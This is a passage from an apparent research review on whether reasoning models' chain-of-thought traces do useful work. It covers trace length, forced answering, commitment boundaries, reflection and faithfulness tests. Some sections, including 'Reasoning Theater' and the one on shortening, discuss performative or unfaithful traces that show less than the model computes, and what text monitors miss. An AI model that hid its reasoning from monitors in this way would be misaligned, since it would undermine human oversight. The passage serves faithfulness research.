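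The same paper reports that rewriting a trace in more words, with the same calculations, usually raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. But the model that finished the answer was given the trace with its numbers hidden, so the fuller prose may simply have made the missing calculations easier to reconstruct.

### Questions within reach

The effect of length also seems to depend on how difficult the question is. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics questions by how often three Qwen3 models answered them correctly. On questions with a success rate between 25% and 75%, accuracy was highest for responses about as long as the average correct one, and lower for those much shorter or longer. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference.

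Part of this pattern comes from the method. If a model answers a question correctly 95% or 5% of the time, there is little room for length to matter. The peak also comes partly from the method. He and colleagues centred the scale on the correct responses, so a peak will appear wherever wrong responses vary more in length than right ones. The finding still helps show where extra text could change the outcome.

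Rewarding length didn't produce better reasoning. When He and colleagues added a bonus for longer responses, traces grew, but the later growth came with more and more repetition. Under a length penalty, one model's responses got shorter and then longer again, mostly because its wrong answers were getting longer. The penalty improved accuracy on many questions that the smallest model had solved 25% to 50% of the time, though training also rewarded correct answers, which may explain some of that gain.

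Their remedy decides separately for each question whether to reward or penalise length. During training, it splits the sampled responses into a shorter and a longer half, then rewards length only if the longer half is more accurate and penalises it if the shorter half is. On one mathematics contest, this raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points over plain GRPO. Across benchmarks, Qwen3-4B used 37% fewer tokens than before the training.

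Encouraging length can work if it is done selectively. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) penalised short responses only when the answer was wrong, and also penalised repetition. Accuracy rose by 4.4% on average on tasks like those in training and by 2.7% on other tasks. Trying another approach could help when the answer is wrong, but there is nothing to gain from continuing once it is right.

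Wang and colleagues also counted the distinct short word sequences in traces during ordinary training. The number rose almost in proportion to length, but the share of sequences that were distinct fell. They infer that repetitive text filled the extra space. They may be right, but any long text reuses phrases, so the share would probably fall even if every new step were useful. The rising count shows that the added text was not all repetition.

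### What shortening removes

Another way to estimate the useful part of a trace is to train the model to write less. In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tracked the shortest correct response a model had produced so far to each problem. Over about 55 training steps, the average length of these shortest responses fell from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000, while the model's overall average response length fell only from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300. By the end, the gap between the two averages was about 5,400 tokens.

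Those 5,400 tokens may not be waste, because the shortest success is partly luck. In the ±1 task, a model that makes 16 one-token guesses will almost certainly get at least one right, so its shortest success is 1 token long. The reliable method takes 50 tokens. Compared with the shortest success, 49 of them count as waste, but without them the model is right only half the time. A short success on a mathematics problem may likewise come from a guess, or from skipping a check that this attempt didn't need.

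The 6,300-token average also includes wrong answers, which tend to be longer, while the average record counts only correct ones. The record can only fall, so one unusually short correct answer lowers it permanently.

What happened when Bian and colleagues used the record as a target shows how far it can mislead. A correct response earned the full reward of 1 if it was at most 10% longer than the record for that problem. Longer correct responses earned a smaller reward, which the researchers varied. These are the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

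| Reward for a longer correct response | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% | 1,510 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% | 2,781 |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% | 5,350 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% | 7,557 |
| Before this training | 81.0% | 4,636 | 27.9% | 12,019 |

When longer correct responses earned nothing, just like wrong ones, the model learned to write very short responses that were mostly wrong. When they earned a reward of 0.5, it wrote less than half as much as before and was slightly more accurate. Across the three models tested, this setting cut response length by 62% to 77%, averaged over five benchmarks, and slightly raised average accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B's responses shrank from 5,315 tokens to 756, while its accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.2%.

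So a large part of the original text was unnecessary, at least after further training. But comparing accuracy before and after training hides some of the accuracy lost by shortening responses, because the training also rewarded correct answers and might have raised accuracy further if the model had been free to write more. The table suggests this, since going from 0.5 to 0.7 lengthened responses and added 7 points on AIME 2024. Accuracy was higher at 0.7 on four of the five benchmarks.

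Successful shortening also does not prove that the removed text was padding. The shorter traces come from a changed network, which may have learned to do in its activations some of the reasoning it used to write out. If so, anyone monitoring the traces would see less of that reasoning.

### Length as a sign of uncertainty

If a trained model writes more when a question needs more working, trace length should carry information about the question or the answer. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested whether a short trace predicts a correct answer. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a shorter trace than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 50%. For OpenThinker2-32B, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, trace length scored an average of 73% across ten question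 sets, about as well as asking the model how confident it was.

Most of the reasoning models in that study had learned by imitating another model's traces. To test reinforcement learning directly, Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The average score rose from 55.8% to 58.5% with GRPO and to 59.1% with Dr. GRPO. The gains are small, but they show that the signal doesn't depend on GRPO's length bias.

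Difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between length and correctness either. Among mathematics questions that GPT-4o had rated as similarly hard, length still predicted correctness better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's ratings may not match what another model finds hard. Length also correlated with the number of "forking" tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait", which appear where the model's next word is especially uncertain. The count of a single word, often "maybe", predicted correctness almost as well as length did.

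Althoubi disputes that reasoning training creates this signal. On MATH-500, trace length scored an average of 87.2% for four models in reasoning mode and 87.8% for four without it. Althoubi attributes the two studies' different results to answer format. Length varies widely on open-ended mathematics but much less on the multiple-choice and factual questions that make up most of the other study.

The comparison doesn't settle what training does, though. Two of the four models without reasoning were Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off. They had still been trained to reason, which could have affected their shorter responses too. The argument that training plays no role therefore depends on the other two models, both from Google's Gemma 3 family, which Althoubi classes as untrained in reasoning.

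Althoubi's results also weaken the idea that hedging words are informative apart from trace length. Longer traces contain more of these words, and for Qwen3-8B, counting them scored 80.7% before a correction for length but only 47.4% after it.

The length of a single trace is an unreliable guide to whether its answer is correct. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a different measure of uncertainty, describes trace length as inconsistent across models. In Althoubi's tests, length lost more of its predictive power on unfamiliar benchmarks than almost any other signal did.

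Longer traces can also go with higher scores rather than lower ones. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better when it wrote more, scoring 0.50 on the quarter of questions with its shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest. Across models, however, length was only weakly related to performance.

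In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested whether trace length tracks the computation a problem requires. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes and the steps that A\*, a standard search algorithm, took to solve each one. The number of steps gave them an exact measure of difficulty. On new mazes of the same kind, the model solved 80%, and its traces were roughly as long as A\*'s. On mazes from other generators, the lengths matched less closely or not at all.

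The model did worst on the simplest test, a set of 100 grids with no walls. It found a valid path in only 5 of them, and some of its traces reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data and depends little on how much computation the problem needs.

This is compatible with what Devic and colleagues found. An empty grid is easy to cross, but it was unfamiliar to a model that had seen only mazes. A model can write at length because it is uncertain, even when the problem requires few steps. A long trace would then be a sign that the answer may be wrong, but not a measure of how much useful work the model did.

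The maze result may not fully carry over to models trained with reinforcement learning, because Palod and colleagues trained their model only to imitate A\*. A reward for reaching the goal might have taught it to stop producing needlessly long traces on an empty grid.

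## Cutting the trace short: when the answer is settled

Length is a poor measure of useful work, so researchers also cut traces partway and make the model answer at once, a test called forced answering. If the forced answer matches the full trace's answer, the text after the cut didn't change the outcome. Answers often settle well before the trace ends, but the later text isn't necessarily all padding.

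### How forced answering works

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces for each question. They cut each trace before the first sentence and then after every sentence. At each cut, they asked the model for "the single, most likely answer" and checked whether it matched the answer after the complete trace.

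Here is how the test might go on the earlier trace for 17 × 24, with invented answers from two models:

| Text kept | Model that needs the working | Model that has 408 ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 398 | 408 |
| Up to "17 × 20 = 340" | 418 | 408 |
| Up to the end of the dots | 408 | 408 |
| Up to "That makes 408 altogether" | 408 | 408 |
| Up to the end of the check | 408 | 408 |

Experimenters repeat this over many traces and plot the share of matching answers against the fraction of the trace kept. A curve that starts high and stays flat means that the model could usually have given the same answer without the trace. A rising curve means that the text is still changing answers. (With four options, even blind guesses match about a quarter of the time, so a curve can start above zero when the model has nothing ready.)

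Lanham and colleagues found curves that varied widely by task. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Without a trace, the model answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly, compared with 28% of the algebra problems, so there was little left for a trace to change on the science questions.

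A trace can also change answers without improving accuracy much. The trace affected answers more on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, than on any other task except AQuA, but it raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

Those traces averaged four sentences, and the model had been trained to be helpful in dialogue, not to reach correct final answers. Researchers now apply the same test to traces of thousands of tokens. They insert the marker that normally ends a model's reasoning, add the opening words of an answer, and record how the model completes it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that about half of all reasoning tokens came after the last change in this forced answer. A perfect stopping rule could save at most that half, and a real one would likely save less, because an observer watching the trace grow can't be sure that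 a given change is the last.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines the moment when an answer settles more strictly, as the first position at which the model prefers its eventual answer by a sufficient margin and doesn't switch afterwards. The paper distinguishes this moment from when the answer appears in the text, and the model's preferred answer from the correct one. A model can settle on a wrong answer, and a test that tracks only the probability of the right answer would miss this.

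Forced answering can also make an answer seem to settle later than it does. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) compared forced answering with free continuation, in which the model continues normally from the cut. Free continuations could recover the correct answer from as little as the first 10% of a trace, and forced answering failed in 42% of these cases. An abrupt demand for an answer is unlike anything the model would normally write, so a wrong reply doesn't prove that the model couldn't have produced the correct answer from that point.

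Between 52% and 88% of tokens came after the answer was recoverable by free continuation. But a free continuation can contain the working that the cut removed. A model that reliably solves a problem would recover the answer even from an empty trace, by solving the problem again. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of the original text was unnecessary.

Some of the text late in a trace lowers accuracy. Wang and Zhu found that stopping early raised accuracy by up to 5.8 percentage points for models in thinking mode, because those models sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

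### What a reader can see

An answer may settle early and the text may show this, in which case a reader loses nothing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a model has settled on and what its text reveals. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that tend to need several steps.

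At each point in a trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They forced the model to answer at that point, applied a probe to its activations so far, and showed the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This text monitor had to predict the final answer or reply that it couldn't tell.

The probe had to combine activations from many tokens to predict R1's answers well. On MMLU, a probe that read one token at a time predicted them only 32% of the time, close to chance, while the combined version reached 88%. When the researchers trained the combined probe on random labels, its accuracy fell to chance. This suggests that it was decoding the answer from R1's activations and not solving the questions itself.

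On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and rose together, at least for R1. Boppana and colleagues summarised the difference in a "performativity rate", which compares how fast two accuracy curves rise:

| Model and comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe against monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
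| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer against monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, probe against monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, forced answer against monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

Suppose the probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 80% to 95% over a whole trace, while the monitor's climbs from 40% to 95%. The monitor gains 0.55 and the probe 0.15, so the rate is the difference, 0.40. A rate of 0.417 therefore doesn't mean 41.7% of the text was performative. A rate near zero doesn't prove that the text kept up with the model either, because the rate would also be zero if the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout.

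The rate also depends on the monitor's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question and to withhold a prediction unless the text showed a clear leaning. Under this rule, a model that reviews all four options before choosing will look performative if its early preference was right. The rate is good evidence that the model had an early preference that the text didn't show, but weaker evidence that the review was pointless, since the same review might have overturned the preference on another question.

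One trace shows such a reversal. Asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, R1 at first leaned towards an answer based on Python 2 rules, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. R1 then noted the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched. In another trace, on the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the first step, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Stopping at 90% confidence would have avoided most of this second trace, but it would have ended the first before R1 corrected its answer.

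Over many questions, stopping on the probe's signal reduces accuracy only slightly. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. But in the detailed results for R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond, each time with 97% of the original accuracy. By either set of figures, R1 needed more of its text on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

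Model size had a similar effect. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU comparison on four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, while for the full R1, with 671 billion, it was accurate almost at once. Models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters fell between these two and differed little from one another. A large model can answer more of the questions without reasoning first, so more of its text comes after the answer is available. However, the probes for the small models were less accurate overall, which would make those models' answers seem to arrive later than they did.

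### Backtracking and doubt

If traces were pure theatre, phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" would appear regardless of the model's internal state. To test this, Boppana and colleagues selected R1's most confident MMLU traces, the 215 of 522 in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. They then used Gemini to mark every step in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation.

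Steps in which the model reconsiders made up 2.0% of the confident traces and 4.5% of the others. The ratio was similar for GPT-OSS, at 5.3% and 9.6%. Confident traces contain these steps about half as often as the others, so the abstract's claim that the steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief is too strong.

The timing of reconsiderations also varied by dataset and model. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common within ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as in stretches without one. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the reconsideration tended to come before the jump. Expressions of doubt therefore carry some information about a whole trace, but a single "wait" doesn't show that the model's answer is unsettled at that moment.

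### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the exact sentence at which an answer settles. They tested gpt-oss-20b (a smaller relative of GPT-OSS 120B), Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. After every sentence they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence, $p_i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

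$$i^* = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In the data, confidence after the boundary always stayed above the midpoint between its values with no trace and with the full trace, although in principle the model could have changed its answer after the largest rise. The rise was also abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence largely settled the answer.

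Gemma's answer often settled after only 13% to 23% of the tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43% to 68%. Up to 87% of a trace could therefore come after the answer had settled.

For these figures, Scalena and colleagues dropped every case in which the model answered correctly with no trace, and every case in which the full trace raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This filter keeps only cases where the trace made a difference, but it also removes questions the model could already answer before the first sentence. Across all questions, the share of text after the answer settled is therefore probably larger.

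They also dropped traces in which two different answers began with the same token, such as 49 and 420, because their confidence measure used only the first token. This removed about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's on AIME 2025, so Gemma's early boundary on that contest is based on only about 40 traces.

To check that the text before the boundary mattered more, the researchers corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces, shifting each chosen number by between 1 and 5. They then forced an answer and compared it with the original:

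| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The contrast is large, but the two conditions differ in more than the location of the errors. The researchers also removed everything after the boundary when they corrupted the early text, so no later restatement or check could fix the answer. When they corrupted the late text, they left the correct derivation in place. Keeping the late text in both conditions would have made the comparison fairer.

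Changing half of the numbers in the late text changed 28% of answers, which shows that the model was still reading that text. This doesn't prove that the model needed the original text, because some of the changed answers may just copy a corrupted number.

The wording of a trace is little help in finding the boundary, because "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after it as before. Some of the hesitation before the boundary was real, though. In many traces, the model reached one or more confident wrong answers and then revised them. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with such intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Longer traces on these problems therefore contained revised answers as well as longer endings.

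Scalena and colleagues then trained a probe to detect the boundary as the model wrote. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b when the probe fired saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy. Waiting for five consecutive signals saved 26% and kept 98%. But on the logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Some of that loss probably comes from the probe firing too early, a risk for any practical stopping rule.

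### Cutting at a settled step

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared different places to cut. It estimated the probability of the correct answer from the activations of nine open models and looked for steps where this estimate barely moved although it didn't match the text. The paper calls these steps "confabulated", and they accounted for 58% of the mismatches it found. Usually the network seemed to have the answer before the text stated it.

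Li and colleagues report that the settled answer did not change during any of the 1,704 steps they examined, and they offer this as evidence that such steps are empty. But they chose those steps because the answer's probability was barely changing, so the result is close to circular.

Their cutting experiment is more informative. In each of 2,088 traces, they forced an answer at a confabulated step and again one or two steps away. Cutting at the confabulated step gave accuracy 2.8 percentage points higher on average, but the difference depended on the task:

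| Task | Traces | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (ProsQA) | 39 | +10.3 |
| Logical deduction | 400 | +8.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 325 | +7.7 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 400 | +4.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 363 | −0.3 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 161 | −0.6 |
| Symbolic logic (PrOntoQA) | 400 | −4.5 |

The last three differences could be due to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that late text is mostly rhetorical on tasks with simple answers, but that a cut removes real work on computation-heavy tasks. The experiment doesn't establish the second claim, though it may well be true. A difference near zero on mathematics shows only that cutting at the chosen step was about as good, or as bad, as cutting nearby.

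The gains on the simpler tasks don't show that these models would have done better by stopping early. Within each trace, the researchers chose the confabulated step with the highest estimated probability of the correct answer, which favours that step from the outset. They also compared cuts only with each other, not with the finished trace.

### Reflection after a first answer

Forced answering finds the point at which a model could answer, but it is simpler to find where the model first states an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 mathematics traces from each of eight reasoning models and had a language model mark every line that stated a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first such line as reflection.

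More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) similarly reports that 85% to 95% of checks in general only confirmed earlier work, and concludes that models overuse them.

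The averages make reflection look nearly worthless. The detailed figures from Kang and colleagues give a different impression for easier problems:

| Model | MATH-500, tokens after first answer | MATH-500, first → final accuracy | AIME 2024, tokens after first answer | AIME 2024, first → final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 90.9% → 93.9% | 14% | 76.4% → 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 92.2% → 97.4% | 26% | 81.7% → 82.1% |
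| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 27% | 89.6% → 90.0% |
| Magistral Small | 63% | 94.0% → 97.0% | 34% | 83.8% → 84.2% |

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 7.8% to 2.6% between its first answer and its last, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 4.8% to 1.6%. Reflection removed two thirds of the errors in both cases, so even DeepSeek-R1's gain of about 3 points is large relative to the 5 points available. Some of these corrections may not be real, because human reviewers disagreed with about 6% of the extracted answers, and an intermediate result mislabelled as a first answer would look like an error that the model later fixed.

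On AIME 2024, the same models gained almost nothing from reflection, although many more of their first answers were wrong. Checking seems to catch slips on problems a model can solve. It does less when the model lacks a workable approach, perhaps because a second attempt fails the same way as the first.

### What a passing check is worth

A check that confirms an answer doesn't change it. Suppose a model's first answer is wrong on 8 problems out of 100. Its checks catch 6 of these errors, and the model corrects 3 of those 6. In the other 97 traces the check doesn't change the answer, so someone who examined the traces one at a time would call 97% of the checks useless, even though checking reduced the errors from 8 to 5.

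The commitment boundary makes this harder to see. In the 3 repaired traces, the forced answer changes during the check, so the boundary falls there or later, and the check counts as part of the reasoning that produced the answer. Only checks that left the forced answer unchanged can lie wholly after the boundary. The finding that text after the boundary never overturns the answer therefore follows partly from how the boundary is drawn. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating this text as functionally useless.

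Over many traces, the gain in accuracy from checking is

$$e\,d\,r-(1-e)\,h$$

where $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong before the check, $d$ the share of those errors that it detects, $r$ the share of detected errors that the model repairs, and $h$ the share of right answers that checking spoils. In the example, this is 0.08 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 3 percentage points, if checking spoils nothing.

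*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) measured several of these quantities for ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time. When a check signalled an error, there usually was one, but the checks missed many errors, and the agents repaired only about half of those they found. So the checks were useful, but much less than their frequency would suggest.

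Another way to measure the value of checks is to remove them from every trace and count the extra errors. Kang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, using a small detector to end its reasoning at the first answer. The model wrote 29.9% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500 the error rate rose from 2.6% to 5.6%. When the model was allowed to continue to a third answer on questions that seemed likely to need it, it recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy and still wrote 24.5% fewer tokens.

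Removing nearly a third of the tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so much of this late text was probably padding or repeated checking. The drop suggests that a minority of the text was preventing errors, although part of the drop may have come from the detector, which could flag an intermediate result as the answer.

### Why difficulty and model family both matter

Boppana and colleagues found that task difficulty largely determines how much of a trace is performative. Scalena and colleagues found that model family matters more. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the position of the boundary depends on two separate lengths. If a model writes $w$ tokens before its answer settles and $a$ tokens afterwards, the boundary comes at

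$$\frac{w}{w+a}$$

of the trace. Difficulty mainly affects $w$. On a question that the model can answer from memory, $w$ is close to zero, and even a short trace comes almost entirely after the answer. On a hard problem the model must work something out first. What counts as hard depends on the model, which is why a larger model can look more performative than a small one on the same questions.

The length of the ending, $a$, depends more on the writing habits a model picked up in training. Token counts from Kang and colleagues roughly show both effects if we treat the first stated answer as the boundary. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of 1,039 tokens before its first answer and 386 after it. Magistral Small wrote 3,547 before and 5,936 after, though its first answers were only about 3 points more accurate. For every model in the table, the share of text after the first answer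 was also smaller on AIME 2024 than on the easier MATH-500.

Kang and colleagues describe this as models reflecting more on easy problems than on hard ones. Reflection does take up a larger share of the tokens on easy problems, and most of the models also state an answer more times on them. But the models don't write more reflection text on easy problems. Qwen3-8B wrote 3,676 tokens of reflection per AIME 2024 problem and 2,345 per MATH-500 problem. Reflection was a smaller share of the total on AIME because the working before the first answer was longer by an even larger factor.

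The choice of questions explains much of the remaining disagreement. Boppana and colleagues compared recall questions with multi-step ones and kept those that the models could answer at once. Scalena and colleagues removed such questions, which narrowed the range of difficulty, so differences between families could show more clearly. A figure for the share of text written after the answer settles therefore means little without the model, the task and the filter.

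### Training on reflections

Text that changes nothing in its own trace might still be useful in training. Kang and colleagues took traces in which a model had reached the correct answer and then restated it many times. They made six training sets by cutting these traces at the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set cut at the sixth answer covered only about half as many problems as the set cut at the first.

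They then trained a Llama model from Meta and a Qwen model from Alibaba to imitate each set. When Qwen3-8B had written the traces, training on the set with the most reflection gave accuracy 4.05 percentage points higher than training on the set with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The models took no more tokens to reach their first answers, but wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response.

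Kang and colleagues suggest this may be because reflections often solve the problem again by another route, so the model sees more ways of solving each problem. If so, the model learned from the reflections in its training data but gained little from writing its own. Training on more traces that corrected a mistake did not clearly change overall accuracy or how often the models turned a wrong answer into a right one.

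That experiment used imitation, but the researchers also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Almost all of the accuracy gain in these two models came from reasoning before the first answer.

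Some of the improvement in first answers may still have come from better checking along the way. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) distinguishes checks on a finished solution from local checks, in which a model questions a step partway through and may correct it soon after. Local checks were about three times as common, at 19.1 per trace against 6.1. When they led to a correction, the corrected step was more likely than the original to be right and to feed into a correct final answer. A count that starts at the first stated answer leaves out most of these local checks.

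## Altering the trace: whether the answer follows the text

Cutting a trace shows when its answer settles, but not whether the answer depends on what the text says. To find that out, researchers change the content of a trace and see whether the answer changes with it. They use several kinds of edit:

| Edit | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a mistake or change a number | The model probably used the altered line | The model ignored the line, corrected it, or found the right value elsewhere |
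| Delete a step | The step mattered, or the room it gave did | The step was unnecessary, or the model wrote it again later |
| Paraphrase | The wording mattered as well as the content | The content was enough, or the model didn't need the text |
| Inject a hint | Text in a trace can steer the answer | The model ignored or rejected the hint |
| Resample from a step | What the model wrote at that step affected the outcome | Other continuations lead to the same answer |

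An unchanged answer nearly always has more than one possible explanation, and much of the work on these tests has gone into distinguishing them.

### Inserted mistakes

Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023, on the same short traces they used for cutting. A second language model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake. The original model then continued from the mistake and gave an answer.

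In one algebra problem, 30% of a population owned a TV, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures and reached 7.2%. When the altered trace replaced 24% with 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. Its answer followed the altered text even though the question still gave the figure as 24%.

As with cutting, the effect depended on the task. Averaged over the position of the mistake, about 52% of answers changed on the algebra problems, 31% on the logic questions and 7% on the easiest science questions. The equivalent figures for cutting were 44%, 26% and 2%. Mistakes changed more answers than cuts did on all eight tasks.

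Some answers probably changed because the mistake misled the model, and others changed by chance because the model sampled a new continuation each time. So this difference doesn't mean that the model needed its trace more than it appeared to when the trace was cut, and on the easiest science questions it rarely needed one.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent knowledge of the model's internal reasoning to compare with these results. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) mentions a related objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally.

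### Why an answer can survive an edit

Suppose an experimenter changes "17 × 20 = 340" to "17 × 20 = 350" in the earlier example, and the model still answers 408. It may have ignored the line because it already had the answer. It may have corrected the error, either in writing or only in its activations. Or it may have taken the answer from the check further down, which reaches 408 by adding 240 and 168. The line was padding only in the first case, since in the other two the model may have used it to reach the answer in the original trace.

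Experimenters can rule out some of these explanations. If they force an answer immediately after the edit, the model has no chance to write a correction. If they also alter the surrounding text, it can't copy the right value from another line. If they let it continue freely, they can see whether it corrects the error. No single experiment can do all three, because the model can't both answer immediately and continue freely.

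### Corrupting a step and deleting the rest

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combined altering with cutting. They corrupted one step of a trace, for example by writing 15 × 2 = 32, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer weakened. The preference, *m*, is the gap between the model's raw score for the first token of the right answer and its score for the best alternative. Their measure, NLDD (normalized logit difference decay), is the percentage of this gap that disappears:

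$$\text{NLDD}=100\times\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the gap shrinks from 8 to 2, NLDD is 75. A negative value means the model became more confident in the right answer after the corruption.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 100 problems per task. On grade-school arithmetic, NLDD was about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder, 97 for Llama and 61 for Gemma. On simple logic puzzles, it was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder and 21 for Llama, but −52 for Gemma, which solved 99% of the puzzles. They conclude that Gemma's reasoning on the puzzles rationalised an answer it already had.

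They also looked for a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption did the most damage. They report that it falls 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and that later steps have little or even negative effect. Their detailed results vary more widely, from 63% to 100%. The horizon came at step 5 or 6 of 8 in arithmetic, steps 9 to 11 of 12 in a bracket-matching task, and steps 11 to 16 of 16 in the logic puzzles. For two of the three models, the most influential step in the logic puzzles was the last one, so no low-effect steps followed it.

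Deleting the later text also makes the scores hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues point out that a low score may mean that the model relied little on the corrupted step, or that the steps before it were already enough. Gemma's negative score is also ambiguous, because deleting the later text may have raised the model's confidence. The traces were also short, and none of the three models was the kind of reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens, so the 70% to 85% figure is weak evidence of how much of a long trace is padding.

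### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to account for the same information possibly appearing elsewhere in the trace. They altered each step twice, once with the preceding text intact and once with the numbers in that text altered too. They shifted numbers by 1 to 3, much as Scalena and colleagues did around the commitment boundary. If the step itself contained no numbers, they deleted it instead.

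After each version, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in *y*, the answer it gave after the full trace. If *s* is the step, *C* the text before it, and *s′* and *C′* the altered versions, the True-Thinking Score is

$$\text{TTS}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y\mid C,s)-P(y\mid C,s')\big|+\big|P(y\mid C',s)-P(y\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

The first difference shows whether the answer needs the step when everything else is in order. The second shows whether the step can support the answer when the earlier text is wrong. Here is how the score might work for the check in the 17 × 24 trace, with invented confidences in 408:

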